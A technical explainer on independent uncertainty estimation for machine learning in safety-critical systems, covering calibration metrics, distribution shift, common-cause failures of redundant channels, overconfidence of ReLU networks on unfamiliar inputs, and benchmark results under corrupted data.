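# Independent uncertainty estimation for machine learning in safety-critical systems under distribution shift

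## What does it mean to estimate a model's risk independently?

Uncertainty estimation in machine learning means estimating how likely a model's output is to be wrong. A system can use this estimate to decide whether to act on the output, slow down, stop or hand the case to a person. This matters most in safety-critical applications such as automated driving, medical diagnosis, aircraft and industrial robots, where a failure can injure people or do serious damage. Most models supply such an estimate themselves. For example, an image classifier that labels a scan "diseased" also outputs a number such as 0.93, which engineers commonly read as the chance that the label is right.

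A model's confidence score comes from the same computation, image and training as its label, so whatever corrupts one can corrupt the other. An independent estimate is a risk estimate whose failures do not become more likely when the model it checks fails. A second model, another sensor or a physical measurement might provide one. Whether it does depends on how often the estimate and the model fail together, and defining this precisely requires a few concepts from statistics.

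### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability a model attaches to its own output being correct. Calibration is the agreement between that stated confidence and the observed share of correct outputs. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be right, and write the condition for perfect calibration as

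$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. No finite test can check this at every value of $p$. Testers therefore sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

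$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ the share correct and $\mathrm{conf}$ the mean confidence.

Suppose a model makes ten predictions, five at confidence 0.9 and five at 0.6, and three of each five are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the upper bin and zero in the lower one. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15. This average is only half the gap in the upper bin, where all of the overconfidence occurs. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which here is 0.3.

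*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) shows two other weaknesses of the ECE. Its value depends on the number of bins, and it ignores every probability except the largest. If two models both answer "no creature" with equal confidence, the ECE does not distinguish them, even if one puts most of the remaining probability on "person" and the other on "animal". A self-driving car might well need to treat those two cases differently.

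Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were worse calibrated than those of a decade earlier, though *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some later families were both accurate and well calibrated. A more lasting problem is that calibration is always relative to particular data. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, calibration and test data all come from one distribution. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, point out that calibration is not guaranteed to carry over to data that differ meaningfully from the training data. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls for calibration to the data a system encounters after deployment. That is sometimes practical, since a pedestrian's actual path can be observed seconds after the prediction, but in many tasks the correct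 answer becomes known late or never.

### Stating the probability of error, and ranking errors first

In Pavlovic's second example, a model classifies ten images: seven of cats, two of dogs and one of a toad. It answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence scores are useless for finding the three mistakes because they are all the same.

A risk score's ability to find mistakes is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random error as riskier than a random correct output. Chance is 0.5, which is what the cat model scores. Conversely, a poorly calibrated model can rank its errors well. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) simulated 10,000 predictions from two models that always agree on the label. The first is perfectly calibrated by design, and the second reports 0.9 plus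 a tenth of the first model's confidence. Their ECEs are 0.02 and 0.45, but both have an AUROC of 0.82 because the rescaling doesn't change the order of the predictions.

The two measures are also only loosely related in real systems. On the sentiment-classification data in *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), excluding one set of only 15 records, the ECE stayed under 10 percentage points while the AUROC fell as low as 0.66. At an AUROC of 0.66, a random correct answer is rated riskier than a random error roughly one time in three.

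Ranking cases by risk and estimating their probability of error support different decisions. A hospital that sends the riskiest 5% of scans to a radiologist needs only a good ranking. If it also wants to claim that the other 95% contain fewer than one error in a thousand, it needs error probabilities that are accurate for the patients it actually sees.

### How the data can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The main kinds differ in which part of the joint distribution of the input $x$ and its correct label $y$ changes.

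| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs (covariate shift) | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | A vision model trained on daytime images runs at night |
| Changed class frequencies (label shift) | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | A screening model moves from a specialist clinic to the general public |
| Changed relation between input and label (concept shift) | $p(y \mid x)$ | often $p(x)$ | Doctors redefine a disease, so the same scan now has another correct label |
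| New classes | The set of possible labels | The known classes | A car built for Europe meets a Chinese traffic sign |

Terms for distribution shift vary between papers. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, count new classes as a form of label shift, whereas *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls their appearance semantic shift. Hodge and colleagues list some mundane causes of shift, including fog heavier than the designers anticipated, a camera that has begun to blur, and a software module that uses Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit.

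Changed class frequencies are the easiest kind of shift to handle, provided someone knows the new frequencies. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives a correction that follows from Bayes' theorem. It multiplies each class probability by the ratio of the class's new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, if a model trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients reports a 0.7 probability of disease, the correct probability in a population where only 10% have the disease is about 0.21. The correction can't handle a new class, because the model has no probability for it.

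An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the training data, and it can occur even in conditions the system was designed for. Hodge and colleagues distinguish the operational design domain, the conditions for which designers claim safety, from the part of that domain the model has learned. The Chinese sign lies outside the European car's domain, but the model may do no better on a rare European sign within the domain if it saw that sign in only a few training images.

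### Noise in the world and lack of knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the world, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili would give even odds in both cases, but could look up the answer to the second in a dictionary.

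The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what one measures. *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) gives the example of a factory camera whose angle makes dust and a material flaw look identical. More labelled images from that angle will not help the model tell them apart, but a worker can turn the part over and look again. Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. *Position* (2025) considers a case where the evidence leaves only two candidate models, which contradict each other with full certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined by disagreement between the models, but close to zero if it is defined by how many candidates remain.

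More data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, contrary to the textbook account. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample with two types of input. All the training data are of the first type, whose labels are fair coin flips. The label of the second type equals a hidden bit that has no effect on the first. No amount of this training data shifts the odds on the second type from fifty-fifty, but a single labelled example of that type reveals the bit. Young also treats the more realistic case in which a small share of the data comes from the second type. The number of examples needed then grows in inverse proportion to that share. If one frame in 100,000 contained the informative condition, 10,000 frames would barely help. The developer needs an observation from another source, which is also the basic reason to check a model through a second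 channel.

### Independence as a property of failures

A channel is one path from the world to a judgement, including its sensor, its processing and its training data. For two channels A and B,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ fails}) + \mathrm{Cov}(A, B),$$

where the covariance is that of two indicators, each equal to 1 when its channel fails and 0 otherwise. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) derives this directly from the definition of covariance. With zero covariance the failures are independent and multiplying the two rates is correct. With positive covariance the channels fail together more often than the product suggests. Separate teams, code and suppliers are grounds for hoping that the covariance is small, but they do not appear in the formula.

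If B is a monitor, a component that judges during operation whether A's output can be used, it fails when it passes a wrong output. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that write and test software, uses the same arithmetic for flaws that a checker misses. The covariance there is positive whenever the situations that make the first component err also make the second miss the error.

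Two camera-based obstacle detectors show how large the effect can be. Each misses 0.1% of obstacles in clear air and 20% in fog. Fog occurs 5% of the time, and the two detectors' misses are independent within each kind of weather.

| Weather | Share of time | Each camera misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Fog | 5% | 20% | 4% |
| Overall | 100% | 1.095% | about 0.20% |

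An engineer who knows only the overall rate would multiply 1.095% by itself and expect a joint miss rate of about 0.012%. The true rate is some 17 times higher. Neither camera influences the other. The whole covariance comes from the fog, and this is what a common-cause failure means: the failure of two or more channels from one shared cause. (Poor visibility is a practical concern too, as in the US investigation of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software.)

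If one camera misses an obstacle, the other has about an 18% chance of missing it too, because the first miss very probably happened in fog. Improving the cameras' performance in clear air would hardly change the rate at which both miss. A sensor that missed 5% of obstacles in every kind of weather would, on its own, miss more than four times as many as one camera. But pairing it with a camera would lower the joint miss rate to about 0.055%, well below the rate for two cameras.

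Testing can hide all of this. On a test track with only clear weather, the two cameras would pass any check of independence and have a joint miss rate of one in a million, but their joint miss rate on the road would be about 2,000 times higher. Their confidence scores wouldn't reveal the problem either if each camera always reported 98.9%. That figure is almost perfectly calibrated over the whole mix of weather but about 19 points too high in fog.

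### What two channels can share

Fog affects both cameras through their input, the most visible thing that channels share. Two networks that read the same image share even more, since mud on one lens obscures the input to both. A confidence score computed inside the model also shares the model's weights. Hodge and colleagues distinguish "filters", detectors built into the model, from "wrappers", separate algorithms placed around it, and they describe the wrapper's predictions as independent. Yet in their account both kinds draw on training data from the same underlying distribution. If nobody collected images of fog, the wrapper has the same gap in its training data as the model, despite using a separate algorithm.

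Errors from shared labels are harder to notice. If annotators overlooked the same kind of object throughout a data set, two models trained on it will both learn to ignore that object, and the omission will count as correct on a test set labeled by the same annotators. Shared hardware is a more familiar problem. One power supply, processor or loose mounting can disable channels that have nothing else in common. Even channels on separate hardware can share a wrong design assumption. For example, two teams that never met may both have read a specification that set the fog limit too low.

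Channels that share none of these can still fail together because some situations are hard for any method, as Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 for independently written programs. Builder, Defender, Breaker expresses this dependence as a coincident-failure ratio, which is 1 for independent failures and higher for correlated ones. The ratio can fall below 1 when designers deliberately give two channels different weaknesses.

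The difference matters in safety-critical uses because they tolerate so few failures. Suppose a requirement allows both cameras to miss the same obstacle at most once in 5,000 obstacles, or 0.02%. The multiplied figure of 0.012% meets this limit, but the true rate is ten times the limit. Measuring the joint rate directly takes more trials as limits tighten. To show at the usual 95% level that a rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. Multiplying the rates from two smaller tests takes far fewer trials, but it is valid only if the covariance is close to zero in the conditions the system will meet.

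## Why can a model stay confident when it is wrong on unfamiliar inputs?

A classifier computes its confidence from a few internal numbers, and nothing in that calculation checks whether the input resembles the training data. The network first turns the input into a list of features, then turns the features into one score $f_k$ for each class $k$. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

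$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

Only the differences between scores matter. With two classes, a difference of 2 gives 88% confidence, and tripling it to 6 gives 99.75%.

The probabilities always add up to one over the known classes, so a network that knows only cats and dogs has to divide everything between "cat" and "dog" even when the picture shows an airplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that the answer may well be confident, if the airplane happens to have some feature that separates cats from dogs. Low confidence is ambiguous too, since it may only mean that several known labels fit. When they compared familiar photographs that had more than one valid label with photographs of unknown classes, confidence-based scores told the two groups apart with an AUROC of only about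 0.6. (Here AUROC compares unfamiliar images with familiar ones, not errors with correct outputs.)

### Scores that keep growing away from the data

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network cuts the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region its scores are linear, $f(x) = Vx + a$. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so the ray can't re-enter one it has left, and because there are finitely many it must end up in a single region for good. From there on, the difference between the scores of classes $k$ and $l$ is

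$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_l(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (a_k - a_l),$$

where $v_k$ and $v_l$ are rows of $V$. The first term grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Suppose the difference is 2 at the edge of the training data and the constant term is zero. At three times that distance the difference is 6, and at ten times it is 20, which corresponds to a stated error probability of about two in a billion. No training example supports any of this growth. It would be justified only if the evidence for the class really did keep accumulating in a straight line.

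Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that for almost any starting input, the confidence in some class tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows. Their proof covers convolutional and residual networks as well as plain ones. It assumes that no region has two classes with identical rows in $V$, a condition that ordinary training would almost always satisfy. It also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded.

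Hein and his coauthors scaled up the pixel values of random noise images until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, and over 98% of them still received more than 95% confidence.

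Some other classifiers become less confident far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each score is a sum of terms that fade with distance from the training points, and Hein and colleagues proved that the class probabilities become nearly equal far from the data. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) found that, in two-class problems, all the fully connected ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities on unfamiliar inputs, while a Gaussian process, a statistical model that falls back on its prior assumptions where it has no data, stayed around 0.5. All the methods were fairly well calibrated on familiar data, so a calibration test there would not have revealed the networks' overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs.

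In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2021) let only one input feature grow, as when a laboratory value in a patient's record becomes extreme. They assume that in the final region every class score has a nonzero slope in every feature. The predicted probabilities then stop changing as the value grows. If each class also has a different slope in the growing feature, one class ends up with all the probability.

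Ulmer and Cinà's main addition is a proof about methods that combine several ReLU networks, either by training an ensemble or by running one network repeatedly with randomly disabled units (dropout). Under the same slope condition, four common uncertainty measures settle at fixed values: the highest class probability, the variance between predictions, the entropy of the average prediction, and mutual information, which is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty. These values can be high, for instance when half the networks predict one class with near certainty and half predict another. But the measured uncertainty no longer rises with distance, so an input a thousand times further out scores no higher. The slope condition can fail, for instance where a decision boundary runs parallel to the growing feature; in one of their two-dimensional illustrations, about 6% of the plotted points violated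 it. The proof does not cover categorical features.

Many newer architectures replace ReLU with a smooth function called GELU, a case that Ulmer and Cinà left open. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a GELU network whose output also diverged on both sides of its data. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, has a larger effect than switching to GELU. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) analysed networks of infinite width that predict a number instead of a class. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without bound, but a single such layer keeps the expected output bounded for any training set. Small ReLU networks behaved the same way in their experiments.

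A model with bounded outputs can still be far too confident, because a score difference that levels off at 6 gives 99.75% confidence however strange the input is. But the extrapolation argument is strongest for plain ReLU networks with unbounded inputs, such as sensor values or medical records. In a modern image model, the features are a more likely cause of overconfidence.

### Information that the features have lost

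Write the features of an input as $h(x)$. If an unfamiliar input $x'$ and a familiar input $x$ have the same features, then

$$h(x') = h(x) \quad \Rightarrow \quad s(h(x')) = s(h(x)) \quad \text{for every score } s.$$

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps an unfamiliar input to nearly the same features as its training data. It makes softmax confidence unreliable, along with any distance, density or anomaly score computed from those features. It can affect inputs that are not obviously far from the training data, if they differ from it in a respect that the network ignores.

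Ordinary training does little to make a network keep information it does not need for its task. A classifier can tell cows from camels using a few cues and discard the rest. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, attribute this to a simplicity bias and note that the discarded information may be what would have marked an input as unfamiliar. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) links feature collapse to a tendency of classifiers to map all inputs of one class to almost the same point. Accuracy on familiar data does not reveal whether features have collapsed. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) illustrates this with networks that perform equally well on a toy problem, although the features of one have collapsed.

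Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily because training had never required the network to tell them apart. A detector that measured distance from the training features reached an AUROC of 0.537 for the dogs, barely better than chance.

They also estimated how much information such features retain in larger models by training a linear classifier on labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with features from the largest network they tested, pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a set of difficult unknown classes was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Because the classifier was linear, this shortfall is an estimate of the lost information, not a strict bound. Larger models lost less information, but the improvement with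 size was very slow.

A safety engineer can test for particular cases of collapse. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) proposes withholding the examples that contain a chosen feature, retraining the model on the rest, and checking how it represents the withheld examples. The test covers only features that the engineer thinks to withhold.

### Cues that were right in training

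A network can also be confident because an input contains a familiar cue. If most training photographs of waterbirds show water in the background, water is evidence for "waterbird", and a network that uses it will be right more often. But the same network can be confidently wrong when a photograph shows water without a waterbird.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021) studied this in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, using a data set of waterbirds and landbirds in which they could set the share of birds shown against their usual background. Suppose that share is 90% and both kinds of bird are equally common. By Bayes' theorem, 90% of the training images with a water background then show waterbirds. A model that used only the background could therefore assign "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 for each of these images and be perfectly calibrated on them, but it would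 assign the same probability to an image of a boat on water.

When Ming and her coauthors showed trained networks landscapes without birds, the networks labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird". In a similar test on hair colour, where most grey-haired people in the training set were men, the network classified 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired.

Stronger correlations between background and bird also made unfamiliar images harder to detect. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the detector wrongly accepted 60% of the birdless landscapes when background and bird were unrelated ($r = 0.5$), and 74% at $r = 0.9$. These averages come from four runs that varied by about 12 points, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The shortcut is only part of the problem, because the detector accepted most of the landscapes even when the background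 carried no information about the bird.

A shortcut matters for independence because it is in the data. A second network trained on the same photographs can learn the same association between water and waterbirds. If it does, both networks will misclassify the boat in the same way.

### Corrections fitted to old data

Engineers often try to correct overconfidence by rescaling the model's class scores. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised for neural networks, divides all the scores by one number $T$ before the softmax. The engineer chooses $T$ so that the model's confidence fits its accuracy on a validation set, which is labelled data held back from training. This rescaling never changes the predicted label, and with two classes it doesn't change the ranking of cases by confidence either.

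A two-class model whose score difference is always 4 reports 98% confidence. If only 88% of its answers on the validation set are correct, setting the temperature to $T = 2$ halves the difference and lowers the confidence to 88%. If the model is then used in a foggy region where only 60% of its answers are correct, it will still report 88%. The right temperature there would be about 10, but finding it requires labelled examples from that region.

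As Hein and colleagues observe, a fixed temperature doesn't stop confidence from growing as an input moves along a ray. The difference between the logits grows without limit, so dividing it by a constant only delays the rise in confidence. If the model gives a dog the same features as a cat, it also gives both the same confidence at every temperature.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz extend recalibration with an "unknown" class. They compute a second uncertainty score for every validation input, relabel the 5% with the highest scores as unknown, and recalibrate over the enlarged set of classes. The model can then express partial doubt about whether an input belongs to any known class. But the relabeled inputs are only the more unusual part of the familiar data, and the correction is no better than the score used to select them.

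### Repairs inside the model

The best-known remedy for feature collapse is to make the features respect distance. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) uses a two-sided condition on any pair of inputs:

$$L_1\, d(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert \;\le\; L_2\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

The lower bound stops different inputs from being mapped to the same features, and the upper bound stops meaningless pixel noise from changing the features much. Once the features preserve distance, a score can measure how far an input is from the training data, or how dense the training data are around it, as in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021).

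*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that constraints of this kind reduce collapse, mostly through residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. Keeping more information can also hurt performance. A digit classifier forced to retain colour did worse on coloured digits, perhaps because it could use irrelevant features as new shortcuts.

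Distance from the training data is also an imperfect guide to error. Rocha and colleagues describe a mathematical test problem in which the training data, given the right rule, already determined the answers to 56.3% of the distant queries, yet distance-based scores marked those queries as the most uncertain. The opposite mistake, trusting a wrong prediction because its input lies close to the training data, is more dangerous. In the waterbird experiments, replacing softmax confidence with a distance in feature space cut the share of unrelated images wrongly accepted from 48% to 0.8%, but the share of birdless landscapes wrongly accepted fell only from 75% to 69%. Distance helps much less with images that share the training set's misleading cues than with images that look like nothing in it.

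Bayesian last layers address the growth of the scores. Instead of one set of weights in the final layer, the model keeps a probability distribution over weights that fit the data, which makes each score difference uncertain too. If the difference has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, a standard approximation for two classes is

$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}, \qquad t = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}.$$

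Far from the data, $m$ and $s$ both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio levels off. If $m = 2$ and $s = 2$ at the edge of the data, confidence is about 78% there and never exceeds 83%, however far away the input moves.

This ceiling depends on the spread of the weights, which narrows as the training set grows. A hundred times more data would typically reduce $s$ to 0.2, and the ceiling would rise above 99.9999%. Li and colleagues saw the same tendency when they fitted a Bayesian last layer to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart. As they added more familiar data, the layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until it approached the performance of an ordinary last layer. A Bayesian last layer also takes its features from the network beneath it, so it cannot distinguish two inputs that the network has mapped to the same features.

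Evidential models output an amount of evidence for each class instead of a single probability. The outputs are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Parameters of (1, 1) and (100, 100) both predict even odds, but the first pair indicates little evidence and the second indicates strong evidence that the two classes are equally likely. Softmax probabilities cannot express this difference. In *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Corbière (2022) uses the evidential output to compute a single score that responds to both confusion between classes and lack of evidence, in order to catch both ordinary mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. However, the same network produces the evidence, and familiar data alone do not determine how much it should assign elsewhere. An unfamiliar input with the features of a well-known class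 will receive that class's evidence.

A more direct approach is to train the model on outliers and penalise confidence on them. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) lists the outliers usually used: noise, corrupted images, mixtures of classes and samples from unrelated data sets. Hein and colleagues used noise images in two ways. One method lowers confidence on the noise images themselves. The other searches near each noise image for the point of highest confidence and lowers it there. The table gives the mean confidence of their networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so the lowest possible value is 0.10.

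| Images shown | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Random noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Photographs of other classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Training on noise eliminated overconfidence on noise and considerably reduced it on images of house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. It did not reduce overconfidence on photographs of other objects, which are much closer to what a camera in use would record.

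Training a model on more realistic outliers helps it detect inputs that resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "unfamiliar". It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the third class, but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In a separate test, exposure to a broad set of outliers improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes. One likely reason is that pushing outputs towards equal probabilities shrinks the differences between class scores, as *AOE* (2026) shows mathematically. A car trained this way could become better at noticing strange objects but recognise pedestrians less reliably in rain.

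None of these repairs changes the image. If fog hides a pedestrian completely, the image may closely match training images of an empty foggy road. Its features will then be familiar, and an accurate distance score will be low. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz see an advantage in building the uncertainty estimate from scratch, without the classifier's features. This avoids inheriting any collapse in those features, but an estimate based on the same image still has no information about the pedestrian.

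## How far do confidence estimates degrade in tests?

In most tests of confidence under distribution shift, researchers train a model on ordinary data, damage the test data in steps without changing the correct labels, and record how accuracy and confidence change. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied this design to images and online advertising records in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, and researchers still cite their results as the point of reference. For photographs, they used 16 kinds of corruption, including blur, at five strengths each. For newsgroup posts and bacterial DNA, they instead tested the models on classes missing from the training data.

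### Calibration on damaged data

Ovadia and colleagues compared plain softmax confidence with temperature scaling, dropout at test time, ensembles of ten networks and several approximate Bayesian methods. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the test data became more damaged. A method that was better calibrated than the others on the original test set usually did not keep that advantage on the damaged versions.

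The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for four of the methods. The first number is the median over the damaged versions of the test set, and the second is the 75th percentile. ImageNet has larger photographs than CIFAR-10 and 1,000 classes instead of ten.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
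| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling cut the median calibration error by more than half. But in a quarter of the damaged versions, confidence and accuracy still differed by 18 percentage points or more on average. In the advertising data, the researchers replaced category values at random to roughly imitate how such values appear and disappear over time. Temperature scaling did slightly worse there than no correction.

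The best method also depended on the data. On handwritten digits, stochastic variational inference, a Bayesian method, was the least accurate on unshifted images but gave the best probabilities under strong shift. Ovadia and colleagues had difficulty getting it to work on larger data sets.

Confidence was least reliable on classes absent from training, where every answer is wrong. Networks trained on ten classes of bacteria correctly identified about 80% of new sequences from those classes. When sequences from 60 other classes were mixed in, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 0.9 confidence were correct, even with the best method.

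Calibration can also worsen during training, before any shift occurs. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that the ECE reached its minimum early in training and then rose, while accuracy barely improved. This happened both in image classifiers and in Llama3-8B, a language model they fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. They measured this on data similar to the training data, so the results suggest only that a fully trained model may already be less well calibrated when its inputs change.

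### Error rankings on damaged data

The main evidence that uncertainty estimates can withstand a shift comes from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), which tested 18 methods on ImageNet with the same pretrained network and the same family of corruptions. The basic network classified 78.5% of ordinary images correctly. At the strongest corruption, accuracy was below 25%, but the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones had hardly changed for all but one method, a distance-based detector of unfamiliar inputs.

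The same experiment on CIFAR-10 gave the opposite result. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, but the ranking of errors also got worse. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of images in ImageNet may explain the difference. That is plausible, but they also used a different network for CIFAR-10, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

They report that calibration was also robust on ImageNet. However, that result covers only the weakest of the five corruption levels. Ovadia and colleagues also found low calibration errors under slight corruption and large ones under stronger corruption, so the two sets of results are compatible.

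In fact, the advertising data in the 2019 study already suggested that probabilities can deteriorate faster than the ability to separate cases. Ovadia and colleagues measured the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true outcome, which has three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}$$

Uncertainty here is the variability of the labels, which no model can change. Resolution measures how far the predictions depart from the overall average in a way that matches the outcomes, so higher is better. Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better. Most of the deterioration on the advertising data came from reliability.

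### What a stable ranking is worth

Confidence scores can rank outputs as well as before while the system that uses them becomes much more dangerous. Suppose a system accepts high-confidence outputs and sends the rest to a person, and it accepts 80% of the correct outputs and 20% of the wrong ones. With two levels of confidence, and ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.80 whatever the model's accuracy, so it doesn't change when accuracy falls and a larger share of the accepted outputs is wrong.

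| Per 1,000 outputs | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 900 | 250 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Outputs accepted | 740 | 350 |
| Wrong among those accepted | 20 (2.7%) | 150 (43%) |
| Correct among those sent to a person | 180 of 260 (69%) | 50 of 650 (8%) |

If an engineer calibrates the two levels on familiar data, the model will output confidences of 97% and 69%. On the shifted data, its accuracy at those levels is 57% and 8%, and the ECE rises from zero to 0.54. Measuring only AUROC would show no change. To bring the error rate among accepted outputs back to 2.7% while still accepting 80% of correct outputs, the system would have to accept fewer than 1% of errors instead of 20%.

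Mucsányi and colleagues saw both effects in their ImageNet experiment. They also measured accuracy after discarding the most uncertain outputs, averaged over all possible discard rates. Stronger corruption increased the gain over the model's plain accuracy, so the uncertainty score became more useful. But the averaged accuracy still fell because the model gave far fewer correct answers.

The example makes the optimistic assumption that the threshold still accepts the same shares of correct and wrong outputs. A shift could instead raise the confidence of all outputs without changing their order. The AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold chosen on familiar data might accept nearly every output.

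*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) shows how much of the practical benefit of confidence estimates can disappear in a medical test. Maganti trained a network to mark blood vessels in photographs of the retina, then added noise and blur to the test images. The Dice score measures the overlap between the marked vessels and the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column shows how much the error rate falls when a human reviews the most uncertain pixels in each image.

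| Damage | Dice score | AUROC for wrong pixels | Reduction in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 | 45.6% |
| Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 | 7.9% |
| Strong | 0.186 | 0.655 | 25.0% |

Maganti emphasises that uncertainty degraded more slowly than the segmentation. Under strong damage, the uncertainty score's AUROC fell by 14%, while the segmentation's Dice score fell by 75%. The 14% figure understates the decline, because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Measured from 0.5, the uncertainty score lost about two fifths of its advantage. Even mild damage removed most of the benefit of human review.

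The exact size of the drop is uncertain. There were only 20 test images, and when Maganti repeated the training on five different splits of the undamaged training images, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.83, a spread about as large as the drop. Maganti recommends flagging whole images instead of individual pixels once the AUROC falls below about 0.70. A hospital would need some labelled images from its own patients to detect this.

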